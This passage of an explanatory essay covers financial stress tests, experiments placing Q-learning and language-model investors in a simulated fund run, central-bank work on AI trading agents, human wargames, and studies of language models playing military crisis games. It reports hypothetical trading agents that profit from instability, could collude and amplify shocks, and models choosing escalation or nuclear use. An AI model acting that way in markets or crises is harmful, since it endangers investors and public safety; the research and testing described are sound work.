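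But the simulated traders chose their prices from the same distributions before and after the rule, so they could not do what the firms had threatened to do. Hayes and colleagues admit that real traders would probably change their behaviour, and that a new strategy could make prices even more volatile. Their model also allows each trader only one order at a time, so a trader who must leave an order in place can do nothing else. The rule would slow real high-frequency traders down less, because they usually have several orders waiting.

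Publishing a test can change how traders and funds behave, just as changing a rule can. If a regulator announces that it will watch for a warning sign, traders have a reason to avoid producing it. If the regulator publishes the shock that funds must survive, many funds may hold just enough cash for that shock and have to sell at the same time when a slightly larger one occurs.

### Asking real firms

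The Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 real firms what they would do in a crisis, instead of writing rules for simulated traders. The firms included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. The Bank calls this exercise, its system-wide exploratory scenario, the first of its kind in the world. Ordinary stress tests measure whether each firm would survive a given shock, and mostly leave out how one firm's response affects the others.

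The scenario was a sudden geopolitical shock that lasted ten business days. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield investors demand on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund went bankrupt. The Bank gave the firms daily values for about 40 market variables, and the firms started from their actual finances on 31 October 2023.

In the first round, which began in November 2023, investment firms worked out their losses day by day and explained how they would respond. Banks said how much they would lend and trade. The Bank of England added up the answers, scaled the totals to the whole market and looked for plans that conflicted. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions, and in 2024 it asked the firms to reconsider their responses.

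The clearest mismatch concerned *repo*, a form of short-term borrowing against bonds. Many investment firms expected to borrow more through repo during the crisis, but the banks said they would generally not lend more at the start of the shock, would tighten their terms, and in some cases might not renew existing loans. A test of any one firm would probably have missed this, because the firm's plan to borrow would look sound without information from its lenders.

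Firms in several sectors planned to sell corporate bonds quickly, but banks were willing to buy only a limited amount and other buyers would arrive slowly. The Bank concluded that this market could "jump to illiquidity", with prices falling fast before enough buyers appeared.

Part of this selling resulted from a safeguard introduced after the 2022 crisis in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, the leveraged funds that many UK pension schemes use. After a jump in gilt yields caused that crisis, regulators told the funds to hold enough collateral to withstand a yield rise of about 2.5 percentage points. In the 2024 results, the gilt market held up, partly because of these reserves. But LDI funds that wanted to rebuild their reserves asked pension schemes for money, and the schemes sold corporate bonds to provide it. A model fitted to the 2022 crisis would probably have predicted too much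 selling of gilts and too little of corporate bonds.

The exercise included only two rounds of responses. In the earlier formula, the shock and two rounds of feedback add up to 1 + k + k², which is about half of the final fall if k is 0.8 and about a quarter if k is 0.9. The shortfall was probably smaller in the exercise, because the Bank's scenario started with price movements close to the largest on record, which already included the effects of forced selling in past crises.

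A more basic weakness is that the results depend on what firms said they would do. The Bank and the firms spent about a year on a simulated two-week crisis, while in a real one managers would have to decide within hours, with their own money and jobs at risk. Firms may also want to look prudent to their regulators, although the Bank reduced this incentive by not grading them individually. The Bank noticed that some firms' answers differed from what they had done in earlier crises, and asked them why. A firm may have learned from experience, as the LDI funds seem to have done, or it may only expect to behave better next time.

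Mismatches between firms' answers are more reliable than the amounts firms reported. If a fund says it will borrow from a bank and the bank says it will not lend, at least one of them is wrong, and the fund should prepare for a refusal. The Bank told participants about such mismatches, so the exercise also served as a rehearsal. If a rehearsal works, firms change how they behave and their answers become out of date. Their positions also change. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market in October 2023 but large net borrowers by the time the Bank published its results.

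The Bank plans to keep modelling the whole system itself and consulting firms about how they would behave. It could simulate the feedback loop hundreds of times, with simulated lenders refusing to lend when real banks say they would refuse. The model would still be wrong wherever firms would act differently from how they say they would.

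## How do AI investors behave in a simulated run?

The Bank of England could only ask fund managers how they would act in a crisis. When an AI program makes the investment decisions, a tester can put the program itself into the simulation and see what it does. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues did this in *Ex Machina* for a run on a mutual fund, in which investors rush to withdraw their money partly because they expect others to do so. They tested two kinds of AI investor in the same game and got nearly opposite warnings.

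### The redemption game

Fifty investors hold one share each in a fund. Twenty of them never sell. The other 30 are AI agents, and each must either redeem its share now or stay invested, without knowing what the others will choose. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. To pay the investors who leave, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, and each payment of 1 costs it assets worth 1.25. The investors who stay bear that loss.

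If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody redeems but only 0.79 when the other 29 agents all do. Staying and redeeming pay the same if exactly 20 others redeem. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by switching alone. Both equilibria exist when θ is between 0.50 and about 0.77. Below that range, redeeming pays more whatever the others do, while above it the fund is sound enough that staying pays more even if all the others redeem.

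Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk, in which the investments double in value with probability θ and otherwise become worthless. Staying pays the same on average in both versions, so investors who care only about the average should act the same way in both.

### Opposite warnings

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each agent keeps an estimate of what redeeming and staying pay at each level of θ. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chooses at random. It then moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. The agents play 500,000 rounds without ever seeing the formula. The researchers repeated the training 25 times.

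The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers prompted each copy with the formula and all the numbers except W, and asked it for a single decision. They repeated this experiment three times.

| Strength of the fund (θ) | Theory | Q-learning, no default risk | Q-learning, default risk | Language model, with or without default risk |
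|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | redeem | redeem | redeem | redeem |
| 0.60 | either | stay | redeem | split |
| 0.80 | stay | stay | redeem | stay |

With default risk, the Q-learning investors kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, so they redeemed even when the fund was sound. The language-model investors never redeemed from a sound fund, but in the middle range of θ some redeemed and others stayed, which makes total redemptions hard to predict.

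*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a short account for general readers, presents this as a contrast between AI that is prone to runs and AI that is unpredictable. That contrast holds in the version with default risk. In the version without default risk, the Q-learning investors switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56. Above that point, they were steadier than the language-model investors, some of whom still redeemed.

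A regulator who simulated only Q-learning investors would therefore prepare for runs on healthy funds, while one who simulated only language models would worry about funds of middling strength. Both simulations model the same fund without programming errors, but each one's results apply only if investors really use the kind of agent it simulates.

### The hot stove

Anand and colleagues attribute the results of the Q-learning runs to the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

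If θ is 0.8 and everyone is staying, staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, or 1.6 on average. If an agent's estimate for staying starts at 1.6 and each default lowers it by 10%, five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94. That is less than the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming, so the agent starts to redeem. The chance that any given five rounds are all defaults is only about 1 in 3,000, but such a streak becomes likely over many thousands of rounds.

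From then on, the agent learns about staying only when it randomly chooses to stay. One good result would raise the estimate to 1.05 and correct the mistake. Random choices are common early in training, so mistakes don't last, but by the end fewer than 1 choice in 100 is random and a mistake can persist. Each agent that leaves also reduces the payoff for those that stay, which lowers their estimates of staying.

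At a θ of 0.80, the agents first learned to stay and only later drifted back towards redeeming, so a tester who stopped training early would have reported that the fund was safe. The drift began earlier when the agents gave more weight to recent results, and the slowest learners had hardly begun to redeem when training ended.

The problem persisted in another variant, where redeeming was also risky. All the investors were active and the fund could run out of cash, leaving those at the back of the queue with nothing. The Q-learning investors still redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.95, because redeeming in a mass withdrawal gave them some chance of being paid, while staying gave them none.

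The size of the loss in a default strongly affected the agents' behavior. In one version, investors recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, but earned less in good rounds, which kept the average payoff the same. At a θ of 0.8, staying would pay 1.81 or 0.75 instead of 2 or 0. The agents then stopped redeeming before θ reached 0.77, so the run on a sound fund disappeared, at least within 500,000 rounds. A mutual fund that holds many different assets rarely loses everything, so this version is probably closer to an ordinary fund than the one that produced the main result.

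### One model, several beliefs

The language-model investors disagreed because they expected different numbers of others to redeem. Anand and colleagues used another language model to extract each investor's reasoning, and found that the investors had worked out almost exactly how many others would have to redeem before staying invested no longer paid off.

At a θ of 0.55, some copies stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that is best for everyone. Other copies redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, assumed the others were equally likely to redeem or stay, or looked only at the worst case. All the copies had received the same prompt, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Nothing in the problem favours one belief over another, so tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to make their reasoning diverge.

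Investors who split between redeeming and staying in one game may all redeem in another, and the risk depends on how correlated their decisions are. If 30 investors each redeemed independently with a probability of one half, all 30 would redeem about once in a billion games. But if a single alarming headline could lead them all to redeem, full runs would be about as common as such headlines. The experiment had no shared news of this kind, and three repetitions were too few to measure how often a rare event happens.

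Private information made the investors' beliefs more alike. In this version nobody sees θ, and each investor gets its own signal, which is θ plus a random error of up to 0.05 either way. An investor whose signal is below 0.45 knows that θ is below 0.50, so it redeems whatever the others do. An investor with a slightly higher signal knows that others may have signals below 0.45 and will redeem, which gives it a reason to redeem too. This reasoning extends upwards from weak signals, and the opposite reasoning extends downwards from strong ones. The result is a single threshold, about 0.57 with these numbers, below which investors redeem and above which they stay.

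The researchers analysed the reasoning of 30 language-model investors at a θ of 0.55, and all of them expected the others to follow a threshold. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, this time because their signals differed. Private signals thus make withdrawals more predictable but do not prevent them. When the signals were noisy, the Q-learning investors redeemed more often than theory predicts, although some stayed.

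It is unclear how well this remedy would work outside the game. In some of its written reasoning, the model identified the problem as a "global game", the economists' term for this set-up, so it may have been applying a textbook solution. Anand and colleagues rewrote the prompt as an everyday story, but only for the version without private signals, and they leave testing the story with private signals to future work. Real AI investors may also buy the same data from the same suppliers, in which case their signals would hardly be private.

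### Would another model or prompt reverse the result?

Changing the payoffs or the training can reverse the warning drawn from the Q-learning results, as it did in the experiments with smaller losses and slower learning. Changing the prompt had a weaker effect on the language model. When the researchers removed every mention of funds and money and called the choices Action A and Action B, fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. Rewriting the prompt as an everyday story made no significant difference. Under all three prompts, the investors disagreed in the middle range.

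The study tested only DeepSeek's language model, so it is unclear whether others would behave the same way. The Q-learning investors also had to learn the payoffs over hundreds of thousands of rounds, including many defaults, while the language model was given the formula for them and never experienced a loss. Some of the contrast may therefore come from experience rather than the type of AI. A language-model agent that kept a record of its past trades might also learn to be more cautious about defaults. Anand and colleagues suggest testing agents that combine reasoning with learning, and markets that include both Q-learning and language-model investors.

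Other simulated markets also suggest that instructions and settings matter. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues put language models into a classic laboratory market where human traders tend to produce a bubble and a crash even though they know the asset's true value. The models mostly traded close to the true value and produced only weak bubbles, whether all the traders were copies of one model or different models competed. Their strategies also varied less than people's. A tester who used them in place of human traders would probably underestimate the danger of a bubble.

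Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, had language models act as value investors, momentum traders and market makers in a market with an order book. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and this market did produce bubbles. The two markets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. But if a model reliably follows the strategy in its prompt, a tester needs to know which prompts firms will use, as well as which models.

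Even settings that have nothing to do with finance can change how AI investors behave. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) had language models forecast prices in markets where the forecasts moved the price. The models reproduced the broad patterns of human experiments when the researchers showed them the three previous rounds and set them to give more varied answers, but they still behaved more uniformly than people. Although this uniformity is a defect in a study of human crises, it may be an accurate and worrying result in a study of markets run by AI, provided that the deployed agents use similar settings.

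### What central banks are testing

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, proposed tests of this sort before most of these experiments existed. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes a hypothetical trading program that learns to profit from other traders' movements and learns that it earns most when markets are unstable. Such a program might behave well every day until a shock arrives and then make the shock worse.

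Hall therefore wanted firms to test trading agents together in a closed simulated market and to search for scenarios that bring out such behaviour. His stress tests would also show how an agent reacts to a shock. Firms would repeat them because an agent that keeps learning can change after it has passed.

The Bank has since begun simulations of its own. In a letter published by parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026, deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. CNA reported that the tests would focus on "herding", in which many agents sell at once and deepen a fall. In a speech that June, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said the Bank was working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

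The work could also help test remedies. Breeden mentioned writing public goals into agents' objectives and adding market-wide switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. A trading halt does not require anyone to know in advance which kind of agent will fail, and Anand and colleagues recommend such safeguards for that reason.

The joint simulation, Project Logos, will have language-model agents and agents with fixed rules manage investment portfolios in an artificial market, and will compare their decisions under controlled conditions (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report, and its questions include what causes correlated behaviour and what effects that behaviour has under stress. In the summer of 2026, BIS still described the project as ongoing, and it does not appear to have published any results.

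Meanwhile, official concern grew. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported on 12 November that Hall had warned that agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Two weeks later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. Business Quarter also reported, in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), that the committee had examined what could happen when several agents respond to similar information. These warnings are not evidence that AI agents have already caused a run.

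Regulators know more about how many firms use AI agents than about how those agents would behave in a crisis. In a survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

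The sources also disagree about how relevant Q-learning is. Anand and colleagues say that algorithms of this type are already widely used in trading. Hall cited a 2024 Dutch survey that found trading firms mainly using simpler statistical methods, with trial-and-error learning as a promising technique for the future. Anand and colleagues want regulators to require firms to disclose what types of AI they use and how they train them, which would help settle the question. Project Logos, as announced, cannot settle it because it compares language models with fixed rules and leaves out Q-learning agents, the kind that ran from a sound fund.

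## What does a wargame with human players show?

In the Bank of England's exercise, firms had months to work out what they would do in a ten-day crisis. Players in a wargame usually have far less time and face opponents who are trying to beat them. Appleget, Kline and Burks say wargames are about human decision-making, and complain that too many people in the US Department of Defense mistake them for computer simulations of combat that produce numbers.

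### How a game runs

The designers write a scenario describing how the crisis began and what forces each side has. The players form teams, traditionally called Blue for the home side and Red for its enemy. In each move, a team discusses the situation and gives orders. Umpires, often called control or the white cell, use rules, computer models or their own judgement to decide what the orders achieve, then tell the teams what has changed. After the last move, the players review the game together and explain what they were trying to do and what they thought the other side was doing. In "free play", the teams may do anything their forces could do in reality, while in a scripted game the umpires settle some events in advance.

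Proud Prophet, a secret American game of 1983, followed this pattern on a large scale. Several hundred people played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks, according to Frank Jones of the US Army War College in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. Thomas Schelling suggested the exercise and led the umpires. He was an economist who had run games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military. Blue used NATO's existing doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war. Defense secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, made Blue's final decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger thought the players would behave differently if they knew he was involved.

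The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. Soviet and allied armies then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. Red responded in kind. Both sides moved on to larger nuclear weapons, first against ports, bridges and other targets across Europe, then against strategic military targets, with heavy damage to nearby cities. The two sides used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither believed the other. Finally Weinberger ordered an all-out nuclear attack. The game ended with half a billion dead, although neither side had wanted a nuclear war.

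### Exploring, training and testing

People run wargames to explore a crisis, to train the players or to test a hypothesis. Exploration needs players who are free to try things, and one game can be enough if it uncovers a problem that nobody had considered. In a training game, umpires may reasonably undo a disaster so that the players can practise the next stage. Testing a hypothesis, such as that a new weapon makes escalation more likely, requires comparing games with and without the weapon, and an umpire who undoes a disaster in one of these games ruins the comparison.

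Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, base much of their case on the players. They argue a successful game depends on something less tangible than its facts and models, and can leave players better prepared to make decisions in real challenges. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, focuses more on what others can learn from the results. He thinks games can produce valid knowledge for planning, but also "valid-looking garbage", and that gaming must become a profession before its results deserve the trust they already receive.

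Proud Prophet seems to have changed the minds of its most important players. According to War Room, Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out several strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing missiles before an incoming attack has landed). Most wargames don't reach the people who can act on their lessons so directly.

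The game's lessons about the Soviet Union are less certain. American planners had assumed that a limited nuclear strike would persuade Soviet leaders to accept a ceasefire, but Red escalated instead. Jones takes this as a sign that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But Red consisted of American officials and analysts, who followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Their refusal to stop was a good reason to doubt the planners' assumption, but it didn't show what Soviet leaders would have done.

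The official review also found that signals that seem clear to one side are hard for the other to understand. This is the stronger result because the two teams shared a language, a culture and often an employer. If Americans with a hotline could not convince other Americans that their intentions were limited, real American and Soviet leaders would probably have found it at least as hard.

Most of the details come from people who took part. The Defense Department has released the official review with large parts blacked out, so Jones relies heavily on Bracken and on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and played Weinberger's stand-in.

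### Moves that nobody listed

Schelling argued for playing games instead of just thinking about a crisis because no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him", as he wrote in a 1987 essay. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) traces the remark to a discussion of why strategists should play through a scenario and then talk about it.

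A human opponent isn't limited, as a programmed enemy is, to moves the designer thought of. This answers only part of Schelling's point. Opponents who went to the same staff college as the designer are likely to miss many of the same things, and a move that occurs to nobody in the room won't be played. The umpires also have to allow an unexpected move and work out its effects, for which they may have no rule.

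Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in the summer of 2002, had both problems. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), a history based on interviews with most of the senior officials. In the scenario, set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 fought a Red team of 90 that participants widely took to represent Iraq or Iran. Blue was testing "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information and technology. General Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, promised free play and said that Red could win.

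Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded Red, concluded that Blue was about to attack and decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack, which Van Riper said took five or perhaps ten minutes, overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

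Somebody had thought of Red's missile strike before Millennium Challenge 2002, although it looks like a move that had never occurred to the other side. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, quotes an intelligence assessment from before the exercise. The assessment said that Red's training was consistent with preparing a nearly simultaneous missile strike on an important American target. The game exposed a failure to take a known danger seriously, which is useful to learn but different from discovering an unknown one.

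Red's communications are a better example of a human opponent departing from the designers' assumptions. The umpires' staff used a computer model to work out how Blue's attacks would affect Red's network. They assumed that when Red lost parts of the network, it would switch to mobile phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept. A computer-controlled Red would presumably have done so. But Van Riper had planned to rely on couriers for his most sensitive messages, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio calls. The staff gave up their assumption only after detailed briefings on his methods.

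### How the umpires changed the result

The sinking of the fleet threatened the rest of the exercise. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing, and the schedule allowed only 36 hours for it. Kernan had the umpires refloat the ships because, he told Zenko, he didn't have much choice. According to Van Riper's report, the umpires counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and based that number on the minimum Blue needed to continue.

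The umpires had some reason to question the original losses, because Blue could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the simulation software, which unfairly helped Red. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience therefore reassessed the attack without hits from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost just one fewer ship, so the flaw doesn't explain the defeat, at least on Red's account of it.

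Other interventions are harder to defend as corrections. The umpires forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and told it to place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. They refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, saying this did not fit his character's mindset, although he says the character he was given was clearly willing to use them. When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four islands, the umpires told Red to script a surrender on two. Blue also could not find Van Riper's character in the simulation, so the umpires scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

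Blue also had weapons that the military did not expect to have by 2007. Van Riper calculated that Blue's ships fired 67 more interceptors at ballistic missiles than would have existed, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He warned readers to draw "absolutely no conclusions" from Blue's success in missile defence.

Zenko describes Van Riper as a prominent sceptic of the new concepts who wanted to demonstrate their faults, and thinks that popular accounts rely too much on his version. But the organisers eventually agreed with his central charge. Although U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* presents the exercise as the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts so far, Zenko found that it also acknowledges that the umpires constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

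The trouble began with the attempt to combine training, exploration and validation in one exercise. Refloating the ships made sense for training, because thousands of troops would otherwise have learned nothing. It would also have been harmless in an exploratory game, since Blue had already learned how its fleet could be sunk. But officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts, and a test that Blue is not allowed to fail cannot validate anything. Rubel uses Perla's definition of a wargame, which excludes the activities of real forces. Millennium Challenge shows one advantage of leaving them out, which is that no troops miss their training if the ships stay sunk.

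In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) use the exercise to teach students how not to design a game. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, still thought it was worthwhile. He credited Van Riper with teaching everyone a great lesson, and by his own estimate Bell later set up at least 20 red teams, whose job is to think like the enemy.

Even a game without a worried sponsor depends on its designers' ideas. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND built rival games about political and military crises. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how each game reflected its division's approach to politics, economics, psychology and culture. Someone who played only one game could easily mistake its designers' approach for a fact about crises.

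### Repeating the same crisis

In a 2018 *Science* paper, Reddie and colleagues proposed a more experimental kind of wargame. Researchers would run many small games instead of one large one, keep the rules fixed, and randomly assign players to versions that differ in a single respect. Running the games online makes this affordable and lets researchers record every move. If decisions differ between versions by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to what they changed.

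The number of games needed is large by the standards of traditional wargaming. Suppose that players use nuclear weapons in 30% of games without a certain weapon and in 50% of games with it. Researchers would need about 93 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Proud Prophet, a single game, occupied several hundred people for 12 days. According to an article at CIMSEC, a centre for maritime security, repeating a large military game under the same rules could show how different factors are related, but organising the repetitions is difficult.

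In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers such as Guetzkow and Hermann ran the same crisis game several times with inexperienced players and tried to generalise from the results, according to the wargaming blog A Horse of Peas. The blog also quotes a standard objection from Bloomfield, who thought that novices learned a lot from standing in for decision-makers but that the exercise had little value for policy. Experts are scarcer and busier, so researchers often have to choose between many novices and a few experts. Programs could play far more games, but they could stand in for human players only if they played as people do.

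One of the larger studies, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), put 580 players in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some teams were told that they could hack the enemy's nuclear control system, and others that their own system was vulnerable. The rest were told both things or neither. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged them to automate their weapons or let subordinates decide whether to launch. Confidence in their own hacking was more dangerous because it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

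The researchers call the design quasi-experimental. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of players, because teammates make their decisions together. In teams of five, 580 players would make only 116 teams. Still, comparing versions of the game is more informative than running a single game. If all the players are bolder than real leaders, this may affect every version equally and leave the differences between them intact. That reasoning works better for the finding about confidence than for the one about fear. A player in a seminar room can feel confident about having a secret cyber weapon, but probably cannot feel the fear of a president who may be about to lose control of the country's nuclear forces.

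To make the games comparable, designers have to limit what players may do, but these fixed rules also remove some of the freedom that made a human opponent valuable. For example, a Red player who chooses from a menu of ten actions cannot send a courier unless the menu includes that action.

### Possibilities and reasons, but no probability

Even a thousand games would not give the probability of nuclear war. That probability is the product of two others:

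P(nuclear war) = P(crisis) × P(nuclear war | crisis)

The scenario assumes that the crisis happens, so the games provide no information about the first factor. Proud Prophet opened with a biological attack on a capital city, and the 12 days of play that followed gave no evidence of how likely such an attack was.

The games produce only a poor estimate of the second factor. If 3 of 10 games end in nuclear war, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 7% to 65%. More games would narrow the interval, but only around the rate for these players, umpires and rules. Nobody dies in a wargame, so some players may launch a missile out of curiosity or because the game is about to end. Others may hold back to look sensible in front of their colleagues. There is no real nuclear exchange to compare the games with, so nobody knows which tendency is stronger or how to correct for the bias.

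Jones argues that Proud Prophet's outcome was no aberration, because games in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly. This makes it less likely that one odd group of players was responsible. But the games are weak evidence of how often a crisis would end that way, since sponsors who want to study nuclear decisions have a reason to choose scenarios that lead to them.

Researchers can also repeat a wargame to collect the arguments players make. A Horse of Peas explains that RAND ran many rounds of its "Day After" games with members of Washington's policy community to find the main schools of thought about what to do. The games produced a collection of arguments that were likely to come up in a real debate. For that purpose, even an argument that only one group makes is worth recording.

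Van Riper's report gives the same kind of information about a decision to start a war. He writes that before attacking, his character knew that Washington had announced a policy of striking first, Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, the ultimatum had a deadline, and two attempts to open talks had failed. When a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait on the morning of the deadline, he saw no option but to strike. A diplomat who reads this can leave the deadline out of the next ultimatum, or answer a request for talks, without knowing how probable the attack was.

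## Do language models play a crisis as people do?

Large language models can play a wargame hundreds of times at little cost and write out a reason for every move. By 2023 the US Department of Defense was testing five of them as military planners in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied what such models would do without human supervision.

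In each game, copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from messages and trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running ten games per model in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

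All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. Average escalation was higher at the end of the games than at the beginning, but most of these increases were small enough to be due to chance. The escalation score gives a nation −2 points for a de-escalating action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-4 never used violence but averaged 9.8 points, more than double the 4.4 of Llama-2-Chat, which occasionally used nuclear weapons.

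In the study by Rivera and colleagues, four of the five models chose nuclear use in about 0.2% of their actions or less, and two of those four, GPT-4 and Claude 2, never chose it. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, chose it about 7% of the time, but this was a raw version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They thought people were more cautious in similar games, but they didn't have people play this one.

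Newer models have behaved very differently in different games. In one 2026 study they reached the nuclear part of the escalation ladder in nearly every game, while in another they almost never chose to use a nuclear weapon. Neither study had human players, so the best evidence on whether models resemble people is still from 2024.

### Experts and models in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with 214 national security experts, who played the same game in 48 teams. The experts had backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academia. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the US president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating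 the crisis.

In the first of two moves, the team recommends a response and decides when the ships may fire and how they may use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese militia. In the second move, China either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo, and the team responds. The two moves offer 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

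GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, separately from the experts. In each game, one model received the briefing and a description of six players, wrote the team's discussion and chose the team's actions.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts (of 21) | Aggressive in move two after aggression in move one | Aggressive in move two after de-escalation in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
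| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

An action counts as a match if the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often the model and the expert teams chose it. This standard is loose because there were so few teams. By a rough calculation, if half of the expert teams chose an action, a model could choose it up to 18 percentage points more or less often and still match.

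The count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 has the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. A model that agreed with the experts about everything except when to open fire would score 20 out of 21 but still be a poor guide to how a crisis might unfold.

The models were more aggressive than the human experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. All three were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. In the second move, all three favoured a surge in defence production. GPT-3.5 also more often activated the civilian reserve or a draft, while GPT-4 chose domestic intelligence work and GPT-4o chose clandestine operations.

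The models did better at reproducing which factors affected the experts' decisions. The experts acted differently depending on China's behaviour, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use models to compare versions of a game, but two of the three factors had no significant effect on the experts, and a model can match that result by ignoring the information.

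The simulated discussions were very different from real ones. The imaginary players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to each other except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". It persisted when the prompt stressed that the players had to discuss the decision to reach agreement, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5. This matters because wargames are run partly to collect arguments, and players who rarely disagree produce few of them.

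Even so, the discussions affected the decisions. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a discussion before choosing, they became more aggressive and closer to the experts. But all three models also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion grew longer. The researchers had seen these results and the human data when they set the discussion length at about 1,050 words per move, so the agreement they report depends partly on that choice.

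Changing the players' age, gender or professional background made no significant difference to any model's choices. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, also made no significant difference. This is perhaps the most damaging result for using models as substitute players. Eighty simulated games are a poor substitute for 80 teams of people because they show how one model's answers vary but leave out the differences between leaders that may decide whether a crisis turns into a war.

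These models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to produce less farcical discussions. They also suggested giving each player a separate model, which might make the players' characters matter more. Testing these ideas would require repeating the comparison with experts.

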